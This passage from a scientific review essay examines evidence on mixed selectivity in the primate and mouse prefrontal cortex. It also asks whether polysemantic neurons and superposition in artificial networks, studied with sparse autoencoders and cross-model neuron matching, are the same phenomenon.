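Training increased mixing and dimensionality in the location task but not in the shape task, which was no easier for the monkeys. In the shape task, the share of neurons that responded to only one variable during the second delay rose with training from 9.0 to 22.6 percent.

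The researchers used a 5 percent significance threshold, so about 5 percent of neurons with no real mixing could pass the test by chance. Most of the figures in the table are close to that level, so the evidence for mixing in untrained monkeys is weak. The rise to 12.3 percent is much more convincing. It was largest in the mid-dorsal prefrontal cortex, where the share went from 8.2 to 21.8 percent.

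The rise in dimensionality is less certain than its tiny p-values suggest. The researchers drew 50 random samples of 200 neurons from each dataset and tested the samples as if they were independent, although they came from the same pool of cells. The measure also counts a direction only if it is strong enough to improve predictions, so stronger responses to the same variables could raise the count without changing the shape of the activity. Finally, the naive recordings came from more monkeys than the trained ones (six against three in the location task), so differences between animals could explain some of the change.

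Dang and colleagues expected more mixing in a harder task that required the monkeys to remember location and shape together. During the second stimulus, they found nonlinear mixing for shape in 4.4 percent of neurons in this task and in 4.1 percent of the same neurons in the shape task. Both figures were around chance, so the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect. Mixing also did not clearly depend on performing a task. When trained monkeys watched the location stimuli passively again, 9.3 percent of neurons showed nonlinear mixing, compared with 11.7 percent during active performance. This difference was not significant.

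Rigotti and colleagues found lower dimensionality when monkeys made mistakes, but Dang and colleagues found no difference in the strength of nonlinear mixing between correct and error trials. This appears to be a failure to replicate the link with behaviour, but the evidence is weak. Dang and colleagues included neurons with as few as three match and three non-match errors, and they acknowledge that so little mixing remained after they equalised the numbers of trials that they might have missed a further drop. They also measured mixing one neuron at a time, whereas Rigotti and colleagues estimated what the whole population could support.

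Work on mice gives clearer support to the idea that training creates mixing. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a maze in which mice saw one cue and, after a delay, a second, then turned left or right depending on whether the two matched. A neuron could appear to combine the cues only because the first cue had weakened its response to the second. To check this, the researchers imaged the same brain areas in four untrained mice that ran through the same maze and got a reward without having to choose. They conclude that the mixed neurons emerged through learning.

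### Learning one rule from the first day

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports the opposite change in dimensionality. Two macaques saw a colour followed by a shape, and the combination predicted reward according to an exclusive-or rule. Blue with a square and green with a diamond led to a reward, while the other two pairings did not. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed. They increasingly looked away early when no reward was coming, which showed that they had learned.

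Most studies begin recording once an animal knows its task, but this team recorded from the first session and divided the sessions into four learning stages. At the start, a linear readout could decode the colour, the shape and their exclusive-or combination from the prefrontal cortex. By the fourth stage, it decoded the colour and the shape less accurately, as well as the shape's width, which was never relevant to the task. It decoded the combination about as accurately as before. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the share of variance along the strongest direction rose from 47 to 58 percent.

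The researchers compared the neurons with two models. In the random model, each neuron has unrelated responses to colour, shape and their combination. In the minimal model, every neuron responds only to the combination. The recorded neurons were consistent with the random model in the first stage and had moved significantly towards the minimal one by the fourth. The team also showed mathematically that the minimal model solves the task with the least firing. It trained artificial networks to minimise

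prediction error + (λ/2n) · |r|²

where r holds the firing rates of the n units and λ sets the cost of firing. With λ at 0 the units stayed randomly mixed, and with λ at 20 they converged on the minimal model. (The networks received the exclusive-or combination as an input, so they show which signals survive when firing is costly, not how neurons compute the combination.)

A population that followed the minimal model exactly would place the eight conditions of this experiment (two colours, two shapes and two widths) at just two points. A readout could make one of the 35 even splits of the conditions perfectly. It would get 75 percent right on 16 others and perform at chance on the remaining 18, for an average of 63 percent. Yet every neuron in that population would be nonlinear mixed, because it would respond to a combination of colour and shape but to neither alone. The monkeys' neurons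 thus lost dimensions while keeping the specific nonlinear mixing that the rule required.

In a second experiment, the monkeys saw two new colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rule as blue and green. One colour in each pair signalled the context in which squares led to a reward, and the other signalled the context in which diamonds did. In the first stage, a neuron's preference for one context with the old colours did not predict its preference with the new ones (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the fourth stage, the correlation was 0.37. A readout trained to decode the context from one pair of colours also became better at decoding it from the other pair, though ordinary decoding of the context had not improved.

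Dimensionality fell again, but not in a simple progression. At first many neurons responded strongly to whether the colours were old or new, which fitted neither model. In the second stage the population resembled the random model, and in the third and fourth it moved towards the minimal one. The electrodes moved before every session, so these are changes between successive samples of neurons, and no single cell was followed from one stage to the next.

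The monkeys also learned faster the second time. In their first three sessions with the new colours, they were better at abandoning unrewarded trials than they had been in their first three sessions with the old ones. The signal for the exclusive-or combination is a better candidate explanation than the shared representation of context, because it generalised across the two sets from the start, while most of the alignment in the context representation came later. The monkeys may also have become used to looking away when they expected no reward.

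These findings conflict less with those of Dang and colleagues than the opposite trends suggest. In the new study's reanalysis of recordings from the same laboratory's shape task, training had again moved the neurons towards the minimal model. Matching is itself an exclusive-or rule. A neuron that responds only to whether two shapes match counts as specialised if "match" is one of the variables, as it was for Dang and colleagues, but as nonlinear mixed if the variables are the first and second shapes. The increase in single-variable neurons in the shape task could therefore be the same change described with different variables.

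In the location task, by contrast, dimensionality rose. The measures may partly explain the difference, since one counts directions that stand out from the noise and the other averages accuracy over all splits, including irrelevant ones. The researchers also suggest training as an explanation. Their monkeys were given the whole task on the first day, and one feature was always irrelevant. Many other experiments introduce a task in parts or switch between blocks, which could encourage the brain to keep information that is not currently useful. The researchers expect tasks with several conflicting parts to favour high dimensionality. On this evidence, learning has no fixed effect on the number of dimensions.

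### Two monkeys with the same score

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* connects the shape of prefrontal activity to how individual animals behave. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four pictures, which signalled whether to choose the same target as last time or to switch. Two pictures were rectangles and two were squares, and each pair had one "stay" and one "switch" picture. Both monkeys had the same high accuracy.

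While the picture was on the screen, the two monkeys' neural activity differed. In the first monkey, a readout of the picture's shape (rectangle or square) generalised best, and a readout of the rule did not generalise until after the picture had gone. In the second, the readout of the rule generalised best and the readout of shape did not generalise at all. The researchers then re-examined the behaviour and found a matching difference in the monkeys' reaction times that they had previously missed. Among artificial networks trained on the task, those that learned quickly resembled the first monkey and those that learned slowly resembled the second.

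The researchers recorded from a wider area in the first monkey, but the decoding results were similar when they used only its neurons from the region sampled in both. A larger problem is that there were only two animals, so any difference between their brains will correlate with any difference in their behaviour. The networks make the connection more believable, because there were many of them and their reaction times showed the same patterns.

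Even so, the result is more about which variables generalise than about how many dimensions there are. It also shows that two populations whose activity is arranged differently can support equally accurate performance, so accuracy alone is a poor way to look for effects of geometry. Reaction times, transfer to new conditions and the kinds of mistakes an animal makes are more likely to reveal them.

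### Blocking the cerebellum's output

All of these studies observe activity and behaviour together. Practice, attention or motivation could change both without either affecting the other. To show that dimensionality affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the dimensionality and test whether behaviour changes.

Israely, Ninou and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*. They trained two monkeys to reach for targets while wearing an exoskeleton on the arm, and implanted an electrode in the bundle of fibres that carries signals out of the cerebellum. Rapid electrical stimulation through the electrode reversibly blocked these signals while the researchers recorded from the motor and premotor cortex.

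With eight targets in a circle, the participation ratio could range from 2, if the patterns for the targets lay in a plane, to 7, if they were unrelated. It was above 5 in normal conditions while the monkeys prepared to move. The block raised it further, and cross-condition generalisation fell. For instance, a readout trained to separate upper from lower targets on the left became worse at separating them on the right.

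Behaviour changed in the same direction. In another part of the experiment, the exoskeleton pushed the arm off course with a force that depended on the arm's speed, and the monkeys learned to compensate while reaching for one target. One monkey occasionally had to reach for a neighbouring target instead. Late in training, less of its learning carried over to that target when the block was on.

A simple model, a randomly connected network, reproduced the neural results. It received a high-dimensional command for each target and feedback in which the targets formed a ring. Weakening the feedback raised the network's dimensionality and reduced generalisation, without any learning in the network itself. The researchers conclude that the cerebellum normally supplies the cortex with information about how the targets relate.

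This is the best causal evidence so far that an intervention that raises dimensionality also harms generalisation, but the block had other effects. It made movements more variable, reduced how much the monkeys learned from each error by 22 percent and slightly weakened their retention. Israely and colleagues show that the extra variability can't fully explain the poorer learning, but a monkey that has learned less about one target also has less to transfer to the next. The stimulation probably also affected other areas that receive cerebellar signals, such as the posterior parietal cortex. The researchers measured the rise in dimensionality on trials without the disturbing force, whereas they tested transfer with it.

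The block also weakened the neurons' responses to the task, which can inflate the participation ratio. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 in each of two directions, and imprecise averages add 0.1 in each of the seven directions. The ratio is then 2.95. Halving the signal's variance raises it to 3.75, although the arrangement of the targets has not changed. Israely and colleagues argue against noise as the cause because the neurons' variability, measured by the Fano factor, stayed the same. But the ratio could still have risen this way, because the signal can shrink while the noise stays constant.

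The eight conditions differed in only one variable, the direction of the reach, so neurons that each responded to a narrow range of directions could supply all seven dimensions without mixing variables. The experiment therefore concerns how smoothly the cortex arranges the values of one variable, and it leaves open whether animals use the dimensions that come from combining several variables.

### Changing only the nonlinear part

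A clean test would change how strongly a population responds to combinations without changing its information about each separate variable, its average firing or its noise. In the example with two pictures and two rules, this means moving two opposite corners of the square up or down. Researchers would first record from the neurons to find the direction in activity space that represents the combination. They would then use light to excite some neurons and inhibit others, in a pattern that depends on the condition, to flatten the square or bend it further.

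The animals would need two tasks that use the same pictures and rules. One requires them to report the picture whatever the rule, and the other requires a response that depends on the exclusive-or combination of picture and rule. The earlier three-neuron example of generalisation gives rough predictions for a slightly bent square, which supports both the exclusive-or and generalisation when noise is low. Flattening the square should reduce performance on the exclusive-or task to chance but leave reports of the picture intact. Bending it until all four conditions are equally far apart should leave performance on the exclusive-or task intact. But if the stimulation that bends the square is also on while the animal learns to report a picture under one rule, the animal's first reports under the other rule should fall to chance.

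General disruption, the main weakness of the cerebellar experiment, would not easily explain opposite effects on the two abilities. The researchers would still need a control in which they push the neurons equally hard along a direction that carries no task information. They would also have to keep the stimulation from becoming a cue, because an animal that can feel a different pattern for each condition might learn to respond to that instead. Stimulating on only a few exclusive-or trials, and rewarding those trials at random, would reduce this risk.

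If the animal still solved the exclusive-or problem with a flattened population, the dimensions recorded in that area would not be necessary for the task. The information about picture and rule would still be there, and cells further on could combine the two in their dendrites, or another area could supply the combination. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment in the areas that receive the signal. The experiment is difficult because nonlinear responses are spread across many neurons, each with its own pattern, so the light would have to control many individually chosen cells within the fraction of a second in which the animal decides.

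## Whether artificial polysemantic neurons are the same phenomenon

Several machine-learning papers treat polysemantic neurons and neurons with mixed selectivity as the same thing. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write "mixed selectivity, or polysemanticity", and *Complete or Sparse* presents the two terms as different fields' names for one property. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who argue that research on brains and artificial networks should share methods, list the two together as a common topic. These papers are not entirely independent, because David Klindt of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory co-wrote the first two. His laboratory's *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026) also links neural coding in biology to the interpretation of AI.

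Neurons with mixed selectivity and polysemantic artificial neurons have a lot in common. A prefrontal cell that fires faster might be responding to a picture or to a rule, and a unit in a language model might be responding to either of two unrelated topics in a text. In both cases, one unit's activity is ambiguous, but the activity of the whole population can show which it is, because other units respond to the same things in different proportions.

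*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) traces the connection further back, to 1996, when Olshausen and Field showed that a sparse code, in which a few active elements represent each image, could explain the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that the neurons in that work were the sparse factors that explained the images, whereas in an artificial network the neurons are the data from which researchers try to infer the sparse factors, called features. A brain area that fitted the original theory would have about one feature per neuron, so the theory is a poor precedent for polysemanticity.

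### A few variables or thousands of features

Neuroscientists usually choose two or three task variables and give each one a value on every trial. For example, a monkey always sees some picture under some rule. By contrast, features in a language model, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French", are absent from most texts. There may be very many of these features, and nobody has a complete list.

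The two fields also use different criteria. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to two of the experimenter's chosen variables, however closely they are related, but it is polysemantic only if its features seem unrelated. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* illustrates this with work by Mu and Andreas (2020) on vision models. Some units responded to conjunctions or other simple logical combinations of concepts, while a substantial fraction responded to concepts with no apparent connection. An experimenter who used those concepts as task variables could say that all of these units have mixed selectivity, but an AI researcher would call only the second group polysemantic.

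The two cases also differ in how many neurons there are relative to the number of things represented. Rigotti and colleagues recorded 237 neurons for 24 conditions, enough to give every condition its own direction in activity space. The main explanation for polysemantic neurons in artificial networks applies when a network has fewer neurons than features to represent.

### Three features in two neurons

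That explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in small networks trained to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Shi and colleagues analyse one arrangement that those networks learned, in which three features share two neurons.

Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. The most even arrangement places the three directions 120 degrees apart:

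w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

activity = f₁·w₁ + f₂·w₂ + f₃·w₃

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the feature strengths, and the two numbers in each direction are that feature's effects on neurons 1 and 2. A negative number lowers the neuron's activity, which in a real neuron requires a baseline firing rate. To read a feature, a downstream unit multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results, and sets any negative total to zero.

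| Active features, each at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the values of −1/2 are interference from the overlap. The threshold removes them, so the readout recovers the feature exactly. When features 1 and 2 are equally active, the readout still identifies both, but at half their true strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the readout. With strengths of 1 and 0.4, for example, the values before the threshold are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. When all three features are equally active, they cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish this from no feature being active.

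Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the three features is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, then when at least one is active, another is active too about 5 percent of the time. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 57 percent.

Larger layers can hold many more features than neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, if at most k of d features are active at once, a suitable arrangement needs a number of neurons proportional to k·log(d/k), provided the decoder searches for the sparsest explanation of the activity. If the decoder is a single fixed set of weighted sums, the number of neurons needed grows almost with the square of k.

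### Packing and expanding

In this example, the activity of neuron 1 is f₁ − 0.5·f₂ − 0.5·f₃. Because this is a sum of separate effects, a neuroscientist who varied the three features would classify the neuron as having linear mixed selectivity. The joint activity of the neurons cannot occupy more than two dimensions, because there are only two neurons.

In contrast to superposition, nonlinear mixing takes a few variables and spreads their combinations over additional directions, as when a nonlinear neuron turned the flat square of four conditions into a tetrahedron. It also usually takes extra neurons. In Johnston and colleagues' comparison, the fully mixed code needed 64 neurons for objects that a pure code could describe with 12. The benefits claimed for nonlinear mixing, such as letting a linear readout solve exclusive-or, therefore don't carry over to superposition.

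A network can do both, however. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which each neuron receives input from a random subset of features and activates only when at least two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, a readout averages all the neurons connected to both features. Each neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity because it responds to combinations, but it also serves many unrelated pairs. The construction works because sparse features seldom activate the wrong neurons. Its guarantee is of little practical use because the number of neurons grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that is about 25 billion neurons, before any constant factor.

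Whether a population uses superposition can also depend on what counts as a feature. If the features are the 64 objects, the pure code represents them with only 12 neurons, three of which are active for each object. The objects' directions overlap. For example, a large red square and a small red square share two active neurons. A readout that adds the activity of one object's three neurons reaches 3 for that object and at most 2 for any other, so a threshold of 2.5 identifies it. The population therefore uses superposition if the features are whole objects, but consists of specialists if they are shape, colour and size. As expected with superposition, readouts can mistakenly detect absent objects when two objects appear together, as with the red square and blue triangle described earlier.

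### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose that a network has two neurons and two features, with one neuron for each feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of value and choice:

r₁ = 0.71·f₁ + 0.71·f₂

r₂ = −0.71·f₁ + 0.71·f₂

Both neurons now respond to both features, so they have linear mixed selectivity, and if the features are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two features' directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere with each other. The weighted sum 0.71·r₁ − 0.71·r₂ gives f₁ exactly, whatever the value of f₂, without requiring a threshold or sparse features.

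When there are more features than neurons, superposition always makes some neurons polysemantic. If every neuron responded to only one feature, the network could represent no more features than it has neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't show that there is superposition, so Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, not by what single neurons respond to.

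Another reason labels for single neurons are weak evidence is that researchers often base them on the inputs that activate a neuron most. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found coherent patterns among such inputs about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

### Too few neurons or an accident of training

Scherlis and colleagues (2022) developed the view that polysemanticity comes from limited capacity. In their simplified network, the most important features get a dimension to themselves, the least important get none, and those in between may share. Sharing is worthwhile only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is high for features that usually stay near their average but are occasionally far from it. For a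 feature that is active with probability p and otherwise absent, it equals

1 / [p(1 − p)] − 3

which exceeds 3 when the feature is active less than about 21 percent of the time. A task variable with two equally common values has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. In this model, a typical laboratory variable would therefore get a whole dimension or none at all. Other networks and training goals may have different thresholds, but the calculation shows why a theory of sparse features may not apply to a balanced experiment.

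Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. At the start of training, the random weights may make one neuron the best match for two features. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, can then preserve this overlap. Such coincidences are common in large networks. If 1,000 features were each assigned at random to one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs would share a neuron (1,000 × 999 / (2 × 10,000)). This explanation resembles the argument that brains mix variables because of random wiring, although here training preserves the accidental overlap.

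More recent results show that capacity matters, but they don't rule out some polysemanticity arising by accident. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into more sparsely connected ones while keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. This made the neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy on logical tasks, especially where many features had been sharing each neuron. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features networks used once they had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors. The number could rise when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, but it fell when the task was complex or capacity was limited. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity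 in a trained model.

### What happens as models grow

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that only some neurons are less polysemantic in larger models. A more general decrease might be expected if neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them. The researchers ran the same inputs through pairs of independently trained models and looked for neurons that were each other's closest match, which they call "Rosetta neurons". The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the vision models from about 80 million to 5 billion.

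The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many shared ones, so the fraction that is shared falls by 60 percent. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend.

Shared neurons also became more selective in larger models. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's output favoured a small set of words or word fragments. The average rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. In vision models, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that activated a neuron most had a single feature in common. The proportion of neurons that passed rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others. One shared neuron in a language model picked out JavaScript from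 a collection of code in several languages almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as a division of limited capacity. Let wᵣ be the importance of the r-th most important feature and sᵣ a measure of how cleanly one neuron isolates it. The network maximises

Σ wᵣ · log(1 + sᵣ), with Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

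where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, each further improvement in a feature that is already clean is worth less. If importance falls as r^(−β), the number of cleanly isolated features grows as N^(1/β), and the observed powers correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. A larger network spends its extra capacity partly on isolating new features and partly on isolating the important ones even better. The remaining features stay mixed.

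The model assumes that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so larger networks never run out of features to pack. Dravid and colleagues say they do not try to distinguish the possible reasons for this, so their results can't show whether the cause is limited capacity or accidents of training. The way they chose neurons also favours selective ones, because a neuron dominated by one common feature is easier to match in another model. The widening of the gap is more informative than its size.

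### Whether brains use superposition

A brain area that used superposition would represent more features than it has neurons, and only a few of those features would be active at once. The neurons' firing thresholds could suppress the interference, much as the readout does in the example. But nobody knows how many features a brain area represents.

The fly's sense of smell shows why features are hard to count. There are many more odours than the fly's 58 input channels, so if every odour is a feature, their directions must overlap. If the features are instead the signals the channels carry, each has its own direction. The information then spreads across a much larger population of Kenyon cells, so the fly's brain may pack features together just before expanding them.

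Activity in some parts of the brain is very sparse. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that, in awake macaques, only about 0.5 percent of the neurons imaged in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex responded to a given natural image with at least half their maximum response. But superposition requires sparse features, which are different from sparse neurons. In the two-neuron example, a single active feature can change the activity of both neurons. We would expect sparse neurons if each neuron were itself a sparse factor, as in Olshausen and Field's theory, but features that each use a small group of neurons could also produce them.

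Liu and colleagues point out some evidence against superposition for prominent visual features. Tuning is strikingly similar across individuals and species, from cells in the primary visual cortex to cells that respond to faces, which suggests that some features reliably get dedicated neurons. *Complete or Sparse* tested the related idea that neurons which cleanly isolate a feature should have close counterparts in other systems. This held in all twelve comparisons between vision models. In the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques, a region that supports object recognition, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. With 110 neurons from one animal and 58 from the other, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

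*INTENSE* found that mixed neurons in mouse hippocampal recordings formed small, sparse populations. In Dravid and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the less selective neurons are a growing majority. But the two studies measured selectivity in very different ways, and *INTENSE* cautions that biological and artificial settings are not directly comparable.

Partial recording is a more basic problem. Suppose an animal's brain contains the two rotated neurons from the earlier example, and an experimenter records only the first. Its activity, 0.71·f₁ + 0.71·f₂, holds two features in one dimension, so they overlap completely. The experimenter would find superposition in the recording, although the two neurons together have none. The same happens when researchers record a few hundred cells out of millions that linearly mix their features. They can avoid this mistake in an artificial network because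 they can read every unit.

### Comparing systems that share the same features

Superposition could also distort comparisons between brains and artificial networks. One common method takes every pair of inputs, measures how similar the responses to them are in each system, and then correlates the two sets of similarities. Liu and colleagues (in the April 2026 paper) proved that, for features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, the result depends on the angles and lengths of the feature directions in each system. If two systems encode the same n features in m neurons each, with independent random weights drawn from a normal distribution, the expected score is approximately

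m / (m + n + 1)

Two systems that represent exactly the same 1,000 features score only about 0.09 with 100 neurons and 0.33 with 500. In simulations, two systems that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features more tightly. Rotating the directions in one system doesn't change the score, because it preserves the angles between them. The distortion therefore comes from differences in overlap, and linear mixing that keeps the features perpendicular and equally strong would not cause it.

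Liu and colleagues recommend comparing features instead of neurons, using a sparse autoencoder. It takes another network's activity as input and lets only a few units in its middle layer be active at once. That layer is usually much wider than the input, and researchers treat each unit in it as a candidate feature. Comparing features this way mostly restored the lost similarity in simulations where the true features were known. For two families of trained vision models, DINO and CLIP, the autoencoder's features from one model usually predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's neurons did. However, Liu and colleagues had trained the autoencoders partly to make that prediction, which could itself have improved the predictions.

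They did not test the method on brains. They write that its success there depends on whether sparse linear superposition describes real neural activity well and how good the available sparse autoencoders are for neural data. They regard both questions as open.

### Sparse dictionaries on brain data

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Many studies that combine such dictionaries with brain data apply them to an artificial system. In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) broke word representations from a language model into sparse concepts and used them to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. The predictions were as good as those from the original representations and much easier to interpret. For example, the sparse concepts made it possible to separate overlapping maps of time,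 space and number in the cortex. The method removes superposition from the word representations, so the result doesn't show that the cortex uses superposition.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used sparse autoencoder features from language models, and a measure of how unexpected each word is, to interpret responses in the human language cortex. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) added a sparse autoencoder to a transformer that decodes activity in the mouse visual cortex. This makes the decoder easier to interpret but does not break down the neurons' own responses.

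In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) replaced the neurons of artificial vision networks with sparse features and found that this typically improved linear predictions of brain activity. They interpret the improvement as a sign that superposition had been hiding similarities between the networks and the brain. But the sparse code also has more units than the original layer and computes them nonlinearly, and these differences alone may explain the improvement.

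Other methods work on the recordings directly. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes DUNL, which breaks the activity of neurons with mixed selectivity into simpler components that occur at particular times. *NLDisco* trains sparse autoencoders on neural recordings to find components that correspond to behaviour or to the animal's surroundings. These tools could help neuroscientists discover variables they had not thought to test. They can't show on their own that there are more features than neurons, because the researcher chooses the number of components. A researcher could use 1,000 components to describe the activity of 100 neurons even if those neurons didn't represent 1,000 things.

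### What carries over to artificial networks

Shi and colleagues advise against treating all neurons that respond to several things as the same phenomenon. Someone interpreting a network needs to tell the different kinds apart, because the kind determines which method can recover the features. The table compares three simple cases that produce such neurons.

| | Rotated features | Superposition | Nonlinear mixing |
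|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | At least one per feature | Fewer than the features | Often more than the variables |
| Response to two features together | Sum of the separate responses | Sum of the separate responses | Different from the sum |
| Feature directions | Perpendicular | Overlapping | Depends on the code |
| What recovers a feature | A weighted sum | A weighted sum with a threshold, or a search for the sparsest explanation | Often a weighted sum, which can also recover combinations |

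A sparse dictionary suits superposition, but it can mislead when neurons respond to combinations. If a neuron fires especially strongly for picture B under rule 2, a dictionary might add a separate feature for that combination or leave the extra firing unexplained. Neither result would show that the network had combined a picture with a rule. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists several projects that investigated whether sparse autoencoders learn features for such combinations.

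Evidence about the purpose of mixing doesn't transfer between the fields either. Rigotti and colleagues found weaker nonlinear responses when monkeys made mistakes, but this doesn't show that polysemantic neurons make a language model more flexible. Similarly, the usefulness of sparse autoencoders in language models doesn't show that brains store features in the same way.

In both brains and artificial networks, being able to read something from a population of neurons does not show that the system uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a readout can detect every pair of sparse features from a suitable untrained layer with random weights. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode a variable from the prefrontal cortex, but in an artificial network researchers can test whether the information is used by changing a chosen direction in the activity and seeing what happens to the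 output.

### Experiments that could tell the cases apart

To test why features share neurons in an artificial network, researchers need to know how many features there are. They could add 1,000 invented symbols to a model's training text, each with its own meaning and frequency, and train many copies of the model with layers of different widths. They would use small models trained on little else, to control how much capacity is available for the symbols. If limited capacity causes the sharing, it should nearly disappear once there are enough neurons for every feature, and rarer symbols should share neurons more often than common ones. If the sharing is accidental, some should remain in much wider layers, and the symbols that share a neuron should differ between copies. Under the simple assumption that each symbol is assigned to a neuron at random, about 50 pairs would still share a neuron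 in a layer of 10,000 neurons, and about five in a layer of 100,000.

In an animal, researchers would need to record nearly all the neurons in a small brain area, or all the fibres that leave it. They would first present many features one at a time to find each one's direction, then present pairs. If the response to a pair differs from the sum of the separate responses, the neurons mix nonlinearly, though researchers would have to test separately for averaging, which would also make the response differ from the sum. If the responses add up and the directions are perpendicular, the code is only rotated. Superposition would require responses that add up, directions that overlap, and more recoverable features than neurons.

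Behavioural tests could then show whether the overlap affects what the animal reports. If two features look very different but have opposing directions in the recorded activity, like any two in the 120-degree example, the animal should tend to miss the weaker one when both appear together. If their directions instead point partly the same way, showing one should sometimes make the animal report the other.
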